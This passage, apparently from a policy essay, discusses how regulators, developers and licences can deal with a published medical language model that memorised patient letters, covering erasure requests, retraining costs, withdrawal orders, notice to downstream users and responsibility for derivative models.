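California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers of these models must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report on the risks of a new or substantially modified model before releasing it. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The California law does not require them to repeat their tests on weights they published years ago. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

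China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is non-binding guidance. Its first version, from 2024, warned that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models that others build on it. The warning covers the problem of derivative models more directly than California's thresholds do, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking them.

### What each remedy can reach

A failed re-assessment can lead to several measures, some of them ordered by an authority and others voluntary. None of them reaches every copy:

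| Measure | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure request from a patient | The developer's records and its own copy of the model | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Order to withdraw, restrict or erase | The copies of the organisation named in the order | Copies held by anyone else, especially abroad |
| Removal by a hosting site | Future downloads from that site | Earlier downloads and other sites |
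| Corrected version | Users who install it | Everyone who keeps the old one, including attackers |
| Notice to users | People whom the developer can contact | Unknown users and private derivatives |
| Defences outside the model | Misuse of any copy, at the point where it would do harm | Personal data that someone has already extracted |

The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) explains that erasure is difficult because developers usually can't tell which weights hold information about a particular person. If they still have the training data, they can remove the person's records and retrain the model. The CNIL expects them to consider this unless the burden would be disproportionate, and the sensitivity of the data is a major factor in that decision. The usual deadline is one month. Developers can extend it by two months for complex or numerous requests,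 and can handle several requests in one round of retraining.

The cost of retraining depends on which training has to be repeated. On a chip with the same speed as before, the hospital group could repeat its own fine-tuning in about 20 hours, which would cost $80 at $4 an hour. The group could hardly call that disproportionate. Repeating the original training of the public base model would take about 500,000 hours and cost $2 million. A patient whose letter was used in the fine-tuning therefore has a much better chance of getting a retrained model than someone whose old forum post was used to train the base model.

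The corrected version can create a new risk, because it allows the kind of before-and-after comparison that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used. If the group removed one patient's letter and published the retrained model, anyone who had kept the old weights could look for phrases that had become less likely. Those phrases might reveal the letter that the patient wanted to hide. Removing many letters at once would make the comparison less revealing, and the group should test whether it still exposes removed letters before publishing the replacement.

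Authorities can do more than individual patients can. The EDPB says that if a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, authorities may fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase part of the training data. If that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. They must consider how serious the violation is, how it affects the people concerned, and whether a milder measure such as retraining would be enough. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

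An order against the developer can still influence what others do. Under the EDPB's opinion, an organisation that uses someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, for example on data from a breach, and it can't ignore a finding by a court or an authority that the developer did. If there were such a finding about the group's model, hospitals and companies in the EU would have a strong reason to stop using their copies, even though the order didn't name them, but the hobbyist and the thief would not.

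Notifying a model's users depends on preparation before release. When someone has exercised the right to erasure, the GDPR requires the controller to tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It is often impossible after open publication because nobody recorded who downloaded the file. The CNIL recommends logging dataset downloads or sharing datasets through an API, and the same could work for weights. If the group had asked for an email address before each download in year 0, it could have written to the clinic and the software firm in year 2. However, a list of users is itself personal data, and some people would avoid being listed by getting the file elsewhere. Tools such as Genmod can help the group find the public derivatives that remain.

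A licence can require users to move to each corrected version, and the CNIL suggests such contracts. The group could cite the licence to a clinic that refuses to update, but it would be little help with a merged model if an uploader dropped the licence two generations earlier.

Defences outside the model are most effective for safety, because a pharmacy that phones the ward will catch a forged prescription produced by any copy of the model. For privacy, they can at least slow an attacker down. The hospital could ask websites and search engines to remove the stolen appointment list. Some people would still have it, but others would lose the information that makes it easy to link a nameless letter to a patient.

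### Who should answer for a derivative

Developers have a good case against being held responsible for everything others do with their models. The hospital group didn't train the clinic's version, had no say in how the clinic trained it, and couldn't inspect it if the clinic kept it private. In the group's tests, the clinic's fine-tuning more than doubled the number of recoverable letters. Making the group pay for that increase would punish it for the clinic's decision. If every developer had to insure itself against anything a stranger might do with its weights, only the largest companies could afford to publish any. The EDPB's opinion supports dividing responsibility, since each controller has to ensure that its own use of personal data is lawful.

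This division can leave a patient unable to establish who is responsible. Suppose she types a few words into an unfamiliar medical chatbot and it completes her discharge letter. The chatbot's page names no parent model, and the uploader uses a pseudonym. The clinic can say that the letter came from the hospital group, while the group can say that the clinic's training made it recoverable again. As Zhang and colleagues argued, membership inference can't prove where the letter came from, and the training records that could settle the matter belong to the organisations she is complaining about.

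Under the GDPR, she can ask the hospital that treated her whether it used her letter for training. According to the CNIL, a developer that still has the training data can confirm this and tell her that the model may have memorised the letter. If the developer can't verify whether the model memorised it, it should say that it can't rule it out. She can also claim compensation under Article 82, and a controller involved in the harmful processing escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. These rights are less useful to someone whose details an unknown company copied from a web page, because that person doesn't know whom to ask.

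A fairer arrangement would give each party the tasks that only it can do. The hospital group has the letters, so it should have to run its extraction test on any derivative a patient identifies, even one it had never heard of. The EDPB mentions a step in this direction, a procedure through which people can report memorised data and explain how to reproduce it. The test would be a small burden on the group and wouldn't make it liable for everything the derivative does. Whoever fine-tuned the model should be responsible for the data they added and for any leak they made worse. The hosting site should be able to contact the uploader without publishing their name.

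This would help the patient with the clinic version and probably with the chat merge, but not with a copy on a private computer abroad. The group could confirm the letter was hers and delete it from its own records, but nobody could make the owner of that copy do the same.
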